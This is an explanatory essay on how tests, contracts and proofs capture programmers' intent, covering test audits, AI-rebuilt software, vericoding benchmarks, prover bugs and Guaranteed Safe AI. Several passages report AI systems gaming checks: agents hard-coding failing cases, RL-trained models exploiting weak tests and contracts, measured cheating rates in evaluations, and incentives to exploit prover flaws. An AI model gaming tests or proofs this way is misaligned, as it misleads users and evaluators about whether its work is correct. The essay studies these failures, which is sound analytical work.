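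Implicit requirements are harder to judge, because a new test may check for behavior in the reference solution that no reader would have known to include. If the description states the requirement, Yao and colleagues treat any solution that violates it as refuted. Otherwise, they count how many models skip the requirement, where a model skips it if most of its passing solutions fail the new test. If no more than half of the models skip it, they assume a reader could infer the requirement and still treat the failing solutions as refuted. If more than half skip it, they blame the description and let the solutions stand. They count models instead of solutions so that a model with many attempts doesn't decide the result alone.

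By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have an underspecified description. One asks for a flag called `is_following_end` on a scrolling log in Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces. The flag could mean that the view is at the end of the log, or that it is at the end and will keep following new entries. The two meanings differ only when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 solutions used the first meaning, but the reference solution uses the second, and the description doesn't specify which is intended. The cattrs task, in which an agent overwrote good fields, is also among the 29, though the ambiguity there may concern a different requirement.

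The rule is sensible for grading models, but it measures what models infer, which may not be what users expect. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement because their training did not reward untested behavior, or because they all misread the task the same way. In Ong and Vikati's experiment, neither coding agent ever limited repeated login attempts. Under this rule, the missing limit would count as a flaw in the prompt, although many site owners would blame the code.

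There are other reasons not to treat the lower scores as the models' true success rates. TestJack examines only passing solutions, so it can't restore the correct ones that strict tests rejected. Its verdicts are also uncertain. A version that uses less compute reuses each new test on all the other passing solutions to the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version refuted 1,863 solutions, but the full audit refuted only 49.2% of them. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified descriptions.

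SWE-ABS, an earlier system, strengthens a test suite in advance, partly through mutation testing, which adds tests that catch altered versions of the reference solution. On the same three benchmarks, it found only 9.9% of the solutions that the full audit refuted. Part of the reason may be that small changes to a correct program don't much resemble the mistakes models make. In Navidrome, for example, the column was missing because the model never wrote a whole part of the feature.

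### What maintainers would accept

A program can behave correctly and still be rejected by a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgments with the results of hidden tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

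METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the models' results so that a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

Some of those changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests were too weak. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. TestJack refuted only 7.6% of passing solutions on the same benchmark. It counts only faults that a test can demonstrate, which may explain much of the difference. It also examined solutions from a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

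The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks that better prompting or feedback could resolve many of the objections. But the models also had an advantage, since the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests.

The 68% figure means that maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, so there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable changes. Standards change over the years, and one maintainer may object to something that another would accept. No test suite can match a line that maintainers don't agree on. Still, the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptance.

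### Rebuilding software from its tests

The test suites most likely to be able to replace a description are those that developers have built up over years for a finished product. Two projects in early 2026 used such suites to rebuild large pieces of software.

Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how one engineering manager at the internet company Cloudflare directed Claude to reproduce Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, at a cost of about $1,100. The project used tests copied from Next.js, and Faulkner calls these tests a specification that could be checked mechanically. Claude wrote each piece along with further tests, and if the tests failed, it read the errors and tried again. The result, vinext, had more than 1,700 tests plus 380 browser tests, and it covered 94% of the features that Next.js offers to developers. At launch it lacked one well-known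 feature, building pages in advance.

A security company, Hacktron, then examined vinext with its own AI system. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal report confirming 24 findings by hand, some of which they rated minor. The worst came from how vinext kept track of visitors. Vinext's tests all passed, but they sent only one request at a time. When requests arrived together, as they do on a real website, one visitor could receive data from another's session.

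A second problem came from an unwritten rule in Next.js, which avoids sharing saved responses between users when a request carries login details. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, the rule grew out of past incidents and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. Vinext didn't have it, so it could send the first user's private page to everyone else. Hacktron sells this kind of examination and has an interest in finding problems, but Cloudflare fixed the ones Hacktron reported. In a later description on Best of JS's *vinext*, Vinext's developers still warn that it can't replace Next.js for every application.

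The second project was a compiler for the C programming language. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents work on it for two weeks at Anthropic, at a cost of just under $20,000. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code that passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He wrote that the checks had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem.

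The fixed tests were not enough to get the new compiler to build Linux. Compiling the kernel is a single large test, and when it failed, all 16 agents worked on the same bug. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, which is known to work. If the kernel then ran, the bug was triggered by one of the files given to GCC. In effect, GCC became part of the specification, and unlike a test suite, it can supply a correct result for any valid C program.

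The finished compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own tools for the last steps of producing a program were still buggy. The programs it produced were also less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimizations off, a flaw that tests of a program's output can miss.

How well the compiler handled programs outside its tests is a good test of the approach. Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM compiler framework, thought several design choices showed Claude working toward passing tests, and expected the compiler not to generalize well beyond them (*The Claude C Compiler*). Early results supported this prediction. The new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a similar tool.

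Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote both tools, had thought it quite possible that Claude had fitted the compiler to its tests so closely that nobody could repair it. He had Codex fix each bug that YARPGen found. One came from assuming that every unsigned 32-bit number also fits the signed format, which is false only above 2,147,483,647. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more wrong translations, so the compiler was much closer to correct than Lattner's criticism suggests.

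If the repaired compiler still mistranslated more than one in 67,000 of the programs a tool generates, such a run of 200,000 would have revealed it with 95% probability. This applies only to the parts of C that the tools cover, and Regehr has no doubt that there are more bugs outside them. Human-written compilers have bugs too. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that every compiler tested with Csmith silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. But Regehr describes the 11 bugs as basic mistakes of a kind he doesn't think his group ever found in GCC.

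In both projects, the model's training data also helped a great deal. Faulkner notes that Next.js appears throughout Claude's training data, and Lattner finds clear traces of GCC and LLVM in the compiler's design. What the model learned in training had already ruled out most of the programs that the tests would have allowed. A company with equally thorough tests should expect worse results if its product doesn't appear in any model's training data.

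### When passing becomes the goal

An agent that retries until the tests pass selects for code that passes, which may not be right. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 20% chance of being right and passing, a 5% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 75% chance of failing. With one attempt, the agent passes 25% of the time and is right 20% of the time, a gap of five points. If it keeps trying until something passes, it always passes but is right only 80% of the time. The gap grows to 20 points even though the tests and the agent's ability haven't changed.

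The effect is worse on hard tasks. If only 1% of attempts are correct and 5% of the wrong ones still pass the tests, about five out of six passing attempts are wrong.

In practice, an agent's attempts are not independent, because it reads the error messages and repairs its code. An error message can help the agent find a real mistake in its code, as happened with many of the compiler's bugs. It can also reveal a single failing case, which the agent can then hard-code, for example by adding a row to a lookup table.

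Training can build this selection into the model. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a coding model for passing tests. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did, whether it solved the problem or found a gap in the tests. In METR's data, the share of changes that passed the tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share that maintainers would accept. METR considers this weak evidence that the difference between the two has grown as models improved, and the trend is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

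Some models exploit the tests themselves, as well as overlooking what the tests don't check. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found this in every one of its capability evaluations. Cheating rates vary widely between models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A passing result is therefore much better evidence from some models than from others.

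A developer can recover some of a test's value by hiding it from the agent until the work is finished. In the example with 20% and 5%, a second set of tests that catches half of the wrong programs would raise the share of passing programs that are right from 80% to 89%. But this works only once, because an agent that sees the failures and tries again is then working to pass the second set too.

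## How can a program proved correct still be wrong?

An agent that keeps retrying can fit its code to any set of tests, because tests cover only some inputs. A proof covers every input, so a lookup table that works for three lists can't meet a contract that applies to all lists, however many rows the agent adds.

To see how a proof can cover inputs that nobody has listed, take some code that finds the largest number in a list:

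```
best = nums[0]
i = 1
while i < len(nums):
    if nums[i] > best:
        best = nums[i]
    i += 1
```

The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the loop starts another pass. Here the invariant is that `best` is the largest of the first `i` numbers. This is true at the start, when `i` is 1. If it is true before a pass, it is still true afterwards, because the pass compares `best` with the next number. When the loop stops, `i` equals the length of the list, so `best` is the largest number in it. This argument works for a list of any length.

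The proof should also show that the loop stops. Some tools make this optional, including the verifier used in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026). Without a proof that the loop stops, a program that runs forever meets every contract, because it never returns a wrong answer.

A complete proof shows that whenever the precondition holds, the program finishes with a result that satisfies the postcondition, provided that certain assumptions about the language, the machine and the surrounding software are true. The code above crashes on an empty list, but the proof is still valid if the precondition excludes empty lists, so a user who passes one in can crash a program that was proved correct.

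### A contract for sorting

Sorting shows how easily a contract can leave something out. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order:

```
assert all(out[i] <= out[i+1] for i in range(len(out) - 1))
```

A function that always returns an empty list passes, because there are no neighbors to compare. So the output should also be as long as the input:

```
assert len(out) == len(nums)
```

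Given [3, 1, 2], a function can now return [0, 0, 0]. The output must contain the same numbers, each as often as in the input, which Python's `Counter` can check:

```
assert Counter(out) == Counter(nums)
```

Now only [1, 2, 3] passes, and the length check has become redundant. For a list of integers, the contract allows exactly one result.

A sorting contract that requires only that the names are in order doesn't limit the running time, and it isn't enough for records. Suppose a shop lists its orders by date, and Bo ordered on Monday and again on Wednesday. If someone sorts the list by customer, the contract allows Bo's Wednesday order to come first. This wouldn't matter to someone adding up each customer's spending, but it probably would to someone reading the history.

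There is a stranger gap in the Python version:

```
def sort(nums):
    nums.clear()
    return nums
```

This function empties the user's list and returns it. The checks run afterwards, when `out` and `nums` are both empty, and all three pass. The contract has to compare the output with the list as it was before the call, which Dafny supports with the keyword `old`.

Experts miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract for finding the elements that two arrays share. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and to appear only once. Expert reviewers had rated the contract "strong", but an empty result satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. Feng and colleagues show a draft contract with a similar gap, for a function that reports whether a list is a rotated version of a sorted one, as [3, 4, 1, 2] is. The draft requires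 the list to be a rotated sorted list whenever the function returns true, but it doesn't require the function to return true for every such list. A function that always returns false therefore meets the contract.

### Vericoding

Experts used to need a long time to write proofs about programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the usual ratio as three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Language models can now do much of this work. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a model write a program and its proof from a formal contract.

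Their benchmark, released in September 2025, contains 12,504 contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The contract requires the result to be a valid list of bits whose value is the sum of the two inputs, but the model may use any method of addition. If the prover rejects an answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total. A script catches common ways of cheating, such as using Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

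| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean needs a more explicit proof. Verus also requires proof that no number becomes too large for the machine to store in the space allotted to it. The tasks differed somewhat between languages, but that doesn't explain the whole gap in success rates. *AlgoVeri* (2026) used identical contracts for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and success still fell from 40.3% in Dafny to 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

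These rates are now out of date. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues built EasyProver, a system in which agents running Claude Fable 5 split a proof into parts and work on them separately. Their paper, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), reported in October 2026 that EasyProver had settled all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, either by proving the statement or by proving it false. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs for every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

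Proofs about more realistic code are harder. Ganguly and colleagues also had an agent solve programming-contest problems in Rust, translated the solutions into Lean automatically, and had another agent write statements to prove about them. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. Part of the difficulty comes from details that don't affect the mathematical answer, such as the limited size of machine numbers.

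A high rate of successful proofs doesn't show that the programs do what anyone wanted. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks. In about 9% the contract was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation of the original. So about a quarter of the proofs were valid but proved something other than what the task's author intended. The sample was small, and they found no translation problems in the Dafny solutions.

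### When the contract is the hard part

*VERINA*, the benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, measures code, contracts and proofs separately. When Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, one attempt per task produced correct code 72.6% of the time, a correct contract 52.3% of the time, and a valid proof only 4.9% of the time. Feedback from Lean helped, but the best model they tested still reached only 20.1% on proofs after 64 rounds of corrections.

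EasyProver has now settled all 189 proof tasks. Ganguly and colleagues report that an earlier system, Harmonic's Aristotle, had settled 183 by proving 160 and disproving 23. A disproof means that the task's program and contract contradict each other. Yet Ye and colleagues had checked that every reference program and contract passed the benchmark's tests.

Models have also become better at writing contracts. Feng and colleagues generated contracts for 188 of the VERINA tasks and compared them with the reference contracts, which people had written or checked. They judged five of the generated contracts wrong or needlessly strict, and 16 of the reference contracts faulty. They were grading their own system, but VERINA's creators had already acknowledged 15 of the 16 faults.

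The faults in CLEVER, a similar benchmark with 161 tasks based on HumanEval, are more widespread. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three coding agents on it and found arguable errors in 80 of its human-written contracts. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings. In 48 of these contracts, the cause was a slip in writing Lean, most often an "and" in place of an "if". For example, a contract that should read "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" would instead read "the list is not empty and the result is its largest number", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

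An agent trying to prove a program correct against that contract will get stuck, but it won't get stuck because a contract is too weak. The proof stage exposed only about half of the flawed contracts. The agent running Claude Opus 4.6 proved programs correct against 34 of them, and the agents did this more often when the error had made the contract weaker.

Training can teach models to exploit weak contracts. Tan used reinforcement learning to train open models in Dafny, rewarding them when the verifier accepted their programs. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak contracts instead of solving the problems. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks, training with several attempts per problem raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using proofs as training rewards, partly because models learn to exploit tests. In their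 system, a separate agent writes each statement so that the prover can't make it easier. This doesn't help if the statement was too weak from the start.

Contracts for larger programs are also harder to write than these short tasks suggest. *VeriBench* includes tasks inspired by fields such as cryptography and medical devices, and agents must write their own theorems. Its score combines whether the Lean code is valid, whether the proofs are complete and how well the theorems cover the reference ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Codex scored 0.42 and Claude Code 0.36. Faults in the reference solutions can also lower the score, so it doesn't measure contract writing alone.

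### Outside the proved code

Even a good contract covers only part of a running system. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This would also be true of a program that returned its input unchanged both times, but lean-zip has further proofs about its compression method.

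The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program verified in Lean. The post's author removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and told Claude to attack it. Claude used fuzzers, tools that run a program on many altered inputs. After 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code but two faults elsewhere.

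One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that part. A 156-byte file can state that it holds several exabytes of data. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that allocates memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. The largest size the computer can represent is 2^64 − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps around to 23. A program could then read a file into a 23-byte space and overwrite whatever came after it. The release notes for Lean 4.29.1, released in April 2026, list the fix (Lean, 2026). No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this fault, because the proofs assumed that the runtime worked.

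According to the post, testing of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a similar result. Random programs generated by Csmith exposed bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimization stages. Proofs evidently remove bugs from the code they cover. The lean-zip experiment is narrower evidence of this than the number of runs suggests, because fuzzers mostly look for crashes and memory errors and may miss wrong results.

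Assumptions can also become false when code moves. Binary search finds the middle of a range with

```
mid = (lo + hi) // 2
```

Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, and a proof can rely on that. Suppose someone translates the verified program into a language with 32-bit integers, and `lo` and `hi` are 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion. Their sum is too large and typically wraps around to a negative number, so `mid` becomes −597,483,648, which isn't a position in any array. The proof is still valid for the Dafny program, but it doesn't apply to the translated one.

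Ganguly and colleagues avoid this problem because their translation from Rust to Lean preserves the size limits. But their proofs are about the Lean translation, so somebody has to trust that it behaves like the original. They tested this by running both versions on the same inputs and keeping only programs whose outputs matched, so that part of the guarantee still depends on tests.

Other assumptions are about the world. The software in the handbrake that released itself on a hot day met its specification, so proving the software correct would not have prevented the release.

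### Faults in the prover

The prover is also software, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, someone published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. This famous unsolved conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd.

The proof was a forgery. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains that it exploited a flaw in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks every proof. When a proof read a field from a data structure, the kernel didn't always check that the structure was the right kind. The forger used this to make the kernel treat one type of value as another, which led to a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and Brossard used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Lean reported that the proof depended on no extra assumptions, and Nanoda, a separately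 written checker, accepted it too. A fix was available four days after the forgery appeared.

Triggering this flaw took a carefully constructed program, so a programmer would be very unlikely to do it by accident. But an agent rewarded for producing proofs has a reason to look for such flaws. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are good at exploiting them.

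A second false proof was easier to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large starting position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Lean allows a proof to rely on running compiled code, so Trail of Bits, a security company, could prove both results and derive a contradiction. The kernel wasn't at fault. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler, so a reader who checked the list would have been warned. EasyProver checks this list automatically and rejects any proof with an unapproved assumption.

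Both faults could undermine any theorem, but forged proofs are rare and developers fixed the faults within days. By comparison, half of CLEVER's contracts were arguably wrong. Someone with an hour to examine a verified program would usually do better to check the contract than the prover.

### Parsers from protocol documents

Parsing is the strongest case for formal specification because its contract is unusually easy to get right. A parser reads incoming data and decides whether it has the expected format. Mistakes in parsers are a major source of security holes, because attackers can send a parser anything. Published standards for network formats describe each message in prose and diagrams, and programmers usually turn these into code by hand.

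In *3DGen*, Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) instead had GPT-4 agents translate the standards into 3D, the small language for message formats. One agent read the standard, another wrote the 3D description, and a third ran the tools and passed on the errors. A solver generated packets, or short messages, some that the description would accept and others that it would reject. The network analyzer Wireshark then checked whether each packet was valid, and the agents revised the description wherever the results differed. A compiler then turned the description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages described and uses memory safely.

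For nine of the 20 formats, at least one of five attempts agreed with Wireshark on every test. For the other 11, Fakhoury and colleagues found that Wireshark didn't fully enforce the standard. For example, the standard for RTP, which carries live audio and video, defines version 2. The agents' description required version 2, but Wireshark accepted others. Two of the researchers corrected the test labels by reading the standards, and 3DGen then had a passing description for all 20 formats.

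The final figure therefore depends on how people interpreted the standards after seeing the disagreements, which could have favored the agents. A comparison with seven descriptions written by the developers of 3D's compiler is more independent. It showed that three of the human descriptions were wrong, and that two of the generated descriptions passed every test but lacked a constraint they should have had.

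Data formats suit this approach for several reasons. The problem is entirely inside the computer, since a parser only has to decide whether a sequence of bytes is valid. The intent is already written down in a public document that lists the fields and their permitted values, and everyone who uses the format has to agree on it. Other programs already read the format, so they can be used for comparison. The 3D language is also so limited that a solver can usually determine whether two descriptions accept exactly the same packets, or find a packet on which they differ. This is rarely possible for programs in a language like C.

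Writing the descriptions still takes care. Fakhoury and colleagues introduce 3D with a simplified example from TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. It describes an option that gives the largest amount of data one message may carry:

```
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8 Length;
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;
```

The letters BE mean that the more significant byte comes first. If the author forgot them, a program could read a size of 1,460 as 46,085, and the proof would still succeed. The packet tests wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because both versions accept the same packets. The description also accepts any length for this option, although the standard gives it as 4. Someone who knows the standard could easily see both problems in a four-line description.

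Microsoft was already using 3D, including in the Windows 11 kernel, before language models could help. Its engineers spent 18 months producing about 5,000 lines of format descriptions. Even in a field this well suited to formal specification, much of the work was finding out exactly what the formats were.

### Is a proof worth having?

Supporters of proof argue that it lets a reader concentrate on the contract and a list of assumptions that many programs share, instead of looking for mistakes throughout the program. The contract also stays the same when an agent rewrites the code to make it faster, so nobody has to review the code again. The lean-zip experiment supports this view, since both faults were in places that the proofs didn't cover.

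A contract can be longer than its program, though. In VERINA, the median contract has four lines and the median program nine, but the longest contract has 62 lines and the longest program 38. Contracts can also be harder to read. Most programmers can spot a wrong expected value in a test, but few can read Lean well enough to notice an "and" that should have been an "if".

Critics worry that calling a program "proved" makes people less likely to check it. Users may assume that a verified program does the right thing, but the proof shows only that it meets a contract they may never have seen. The errors in the contracts of CLEVER, a published benchmark, remained until Sosso and colleagues compared the contracts with the task descriptions.

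The critics are right about that user, but they object to how people treat the contract, not to the proof itself. A proof is most useful when many people depend on one contract and some of them read it closely, as with network formats, compression and compilers. It is much less useful for a one-off program whose owner can't read the contract. That owner may get more from seeing a few examples, even though they cover far fewer inputs.

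## Are there intentions that no formal specification can state?

Some intentions look hard to write down in any notation. A formal language may have no way to express them, they may concern the world outside the program, or people may disagree about what would satisfy them. By contrast, if a contract contains an "and" that should have been an "if", somebody who notices can correct it.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

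Suppose a program handles a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must not reveal it. The contract requires only that the output be 0 or 1, and both of these functions satisfy it:

```
def coin(secret):
    return random.choice([0, 1])

def leak(secret):
    return secret
```

The second function reveals the secret. A stricter contract won't help if it checks the secret and the output of one run at a time. For example, when the secret is 1 and `leak` returns 1, `coin` could have returned 1 as well. Every run of `leak` is also a possible run of `coin`, so any such check that accepts every possible run of `coin` must accept `leak` too.

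*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) separates two types of requirement. A trace property is one that each run meets or violates by itself, such as "never write to the network after reading a file". A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs a program can produce. Keeping a secret is a hyperproperty because whether one run is harmless depends on what the program would have done with a different secret. An average response time below one second across all runs is also a hyperproperty, since a run that takes three seconds may be fine if such runs are rare.

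A programmer can't always avoid the problem by requiring the trace property that the program never reads the secret. A login page, for example, has to read something about the stored password to check a guess.

The better solution is to compare two runs:

```
assert f(secret=0) == f(secret=1)
```

This rejects `leak`, which returns 0 and then 1. It also wrongly rejects `coin`, which reveals nothing but may return two different bits. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a definition that handles random programs better. It requires that for any two runs, there is a possible third run with the secret of the first and the visible output of the second. `coin` meets this condition, but `leak` doesn't because it can never return 1 when the secret is 0.

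Even this condition is too weak for some purposes. A program that returns the secret 99% of the time and the opposite bit otherwise would satisfy it, since all four combinations of secret and output can occur. To exclude that program, the contract must include the equally formal requirement that each output have the same probability whatever the secret is.

Logics for such requirements now exist. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several runs at once, where standard temporal logics refer to one. Older tools can also handle some of these requirements through self-composition, which combines copies of a program into one larger program, so that a requirement on two runs of the original becomes an ordinary requirement on one run of the combination. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal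 Logic of Actions (TLA)* uses this technique with tools that engineers already apply to industrial designs.

Particular languages therefore couldn't state "does not leak the secret", but a richer language could. Clarkson and Schneider go further and call hyperproperties expressively complete, because every requirement on a set of runs is a hyperproperty by definition. But most hyperproperties have no formula in any given language, because a language has only as many formulas as there are whole numbers, and there are more sets of runs than that. Using English instead of logic wouldn't help, because English sentences are finite too.

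A two-run contract also protects only against leaks through the observations it mentions. The insecure Django password function, which leaked information through its timing, would satisfy a contract that compares only returned values. To rule it out, whoever writes the contract has to know that attackers can measure running time.

### Programs and the world

Whether a contract includes everything an attacker can observe is a question about the world. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) builds a general argument on such questions. It describes how, on October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

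Smith argues that a proof of the warning software would not have prevented this. Designers describe the world through a model, which has to leave most things out, and they write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof compares the specification with the program. If the model omits the moon, so does the specification, and the proof can still succeed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call what a proof establishes "relative consistency" and thought calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

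Smith's other example is a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer specifies a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a maximum of 200 watts and a volume of half a cubic meter. This contract can be too weak, because a cold plastic bag might satisfy it, as might a machine that flings projectiles when someone opens the door. It can also be too strong, because a good refrigerator will fail the temperature requirement if a customer unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside.

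These examples support different conclusions. "Ignore echoes from the moon" is no harder to formalize than "report echoes from missiles", so the designers left it out because they didn't think of it, not because they had no way to write it. The refrigerator better supports Smith's view that nobody can list everything a buyer relies on. General terms shorten the list, since "no part may leave the machine at speed" covers every projectile. Zave and Jackson's method also helps, because the author writes down assumptions such as "upright, plugged in and free of toasters", which other people can then question. But neither approach lets anyone show that the list is complete.

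Smith accepted that attempting a proof exposes many mistakes, and that some subjects, such as warehouse inventories, are regular enough to model fairly well. For everything else he trusted experience more than proof. He thought people come to accept a program because it works reliably in actual use, where failures can be tolerated. That is reasonable advice for a shopping site, but it was no use for the missile defenses Smith was writing about, because nobody could try them out in a real war.

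In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer attacked program verification on different grounds. According to Paulson's summary in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Fetzer argued that a program is something stored in the memory of a physical computer, not a mathematical object, so a proof about the abstract program can't guarantee what the computer will do. He concluded that program verification was impossible in principle.

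Ten researchers replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, because verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. One of them, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, wrote decades later in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. The two views are compatible, because verification can be worth doing even though it does not catch the more dangerous mistakes.

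Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is simply "true", one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including a program running on real hardware. This is enough to refute the claim, but it relies on a specification that excludes nothing.

A more useful reply separates two meanings of "program". Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, reserves that word for the mathematical object and uses "code" for what a machine executes. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, similarly argues that a proof can establish claims about the abstract program, while claims about the physical device require experiments. Turner concedes to Fetzer that some physical part of the system will always need testing.

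Given that distinction, Fetzer's argument still limits what we can prove, but not what a specification can state. For example, "The alarm sounds within two seconds of smoke reaching the sensor" is an exact requirement on a physical device, and an engineer can check it with a stopwatch.

### Specifying harm

The same dispute has recurred on a larger scale in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems come with mathematical guarantees. Each guarantee needs a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

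A specification may have to define harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is hard. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice takes a very detailed model of what people do with advice. The alternative is to forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Their scale of specifications runs from level 0, with no specification at all, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. Engineers already write specifications for limited properties, such as that a robot must not collide with anything.

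In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that formal verification can soon work for the threats that matter most. One proposed use is to prevent DNA synthesis machines from making anything dangerous. Dickson argues that a proof would need a full definition of harm and a precise simulation of a virus in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone must still show that the model matches the world.

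Nora Ammann, who worked on the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, a proof that covers every temperature below 50 also covers the real one. This answers the complaint that models are imprecise, but it doesn't help with things missing from the model altogether, like the moon at Thule. One commenter also asked how anybody would build such a cautious model of human psychology.

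Steve Omohundro, another contributor to the proposal, replies in the same discussion that nobody meant to prove DNA sequences harmless. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would refuse to make any others. The formal requirement is then easy to state:

```
assert sequence in approved
```

This design is sensible and doesn't need Dickson's simulation. But the specification no longer mentions harm. The board decides what is harmful, by whatever means it has, and the proof shows only that the machine obeys the board. The contract is also too strong, since the machine will refuse a harmless new sequence until the board approves it. Most people would accept that for a machine that could make smallpox, but a chatbot restricted to approved sentences would be nearly useless.

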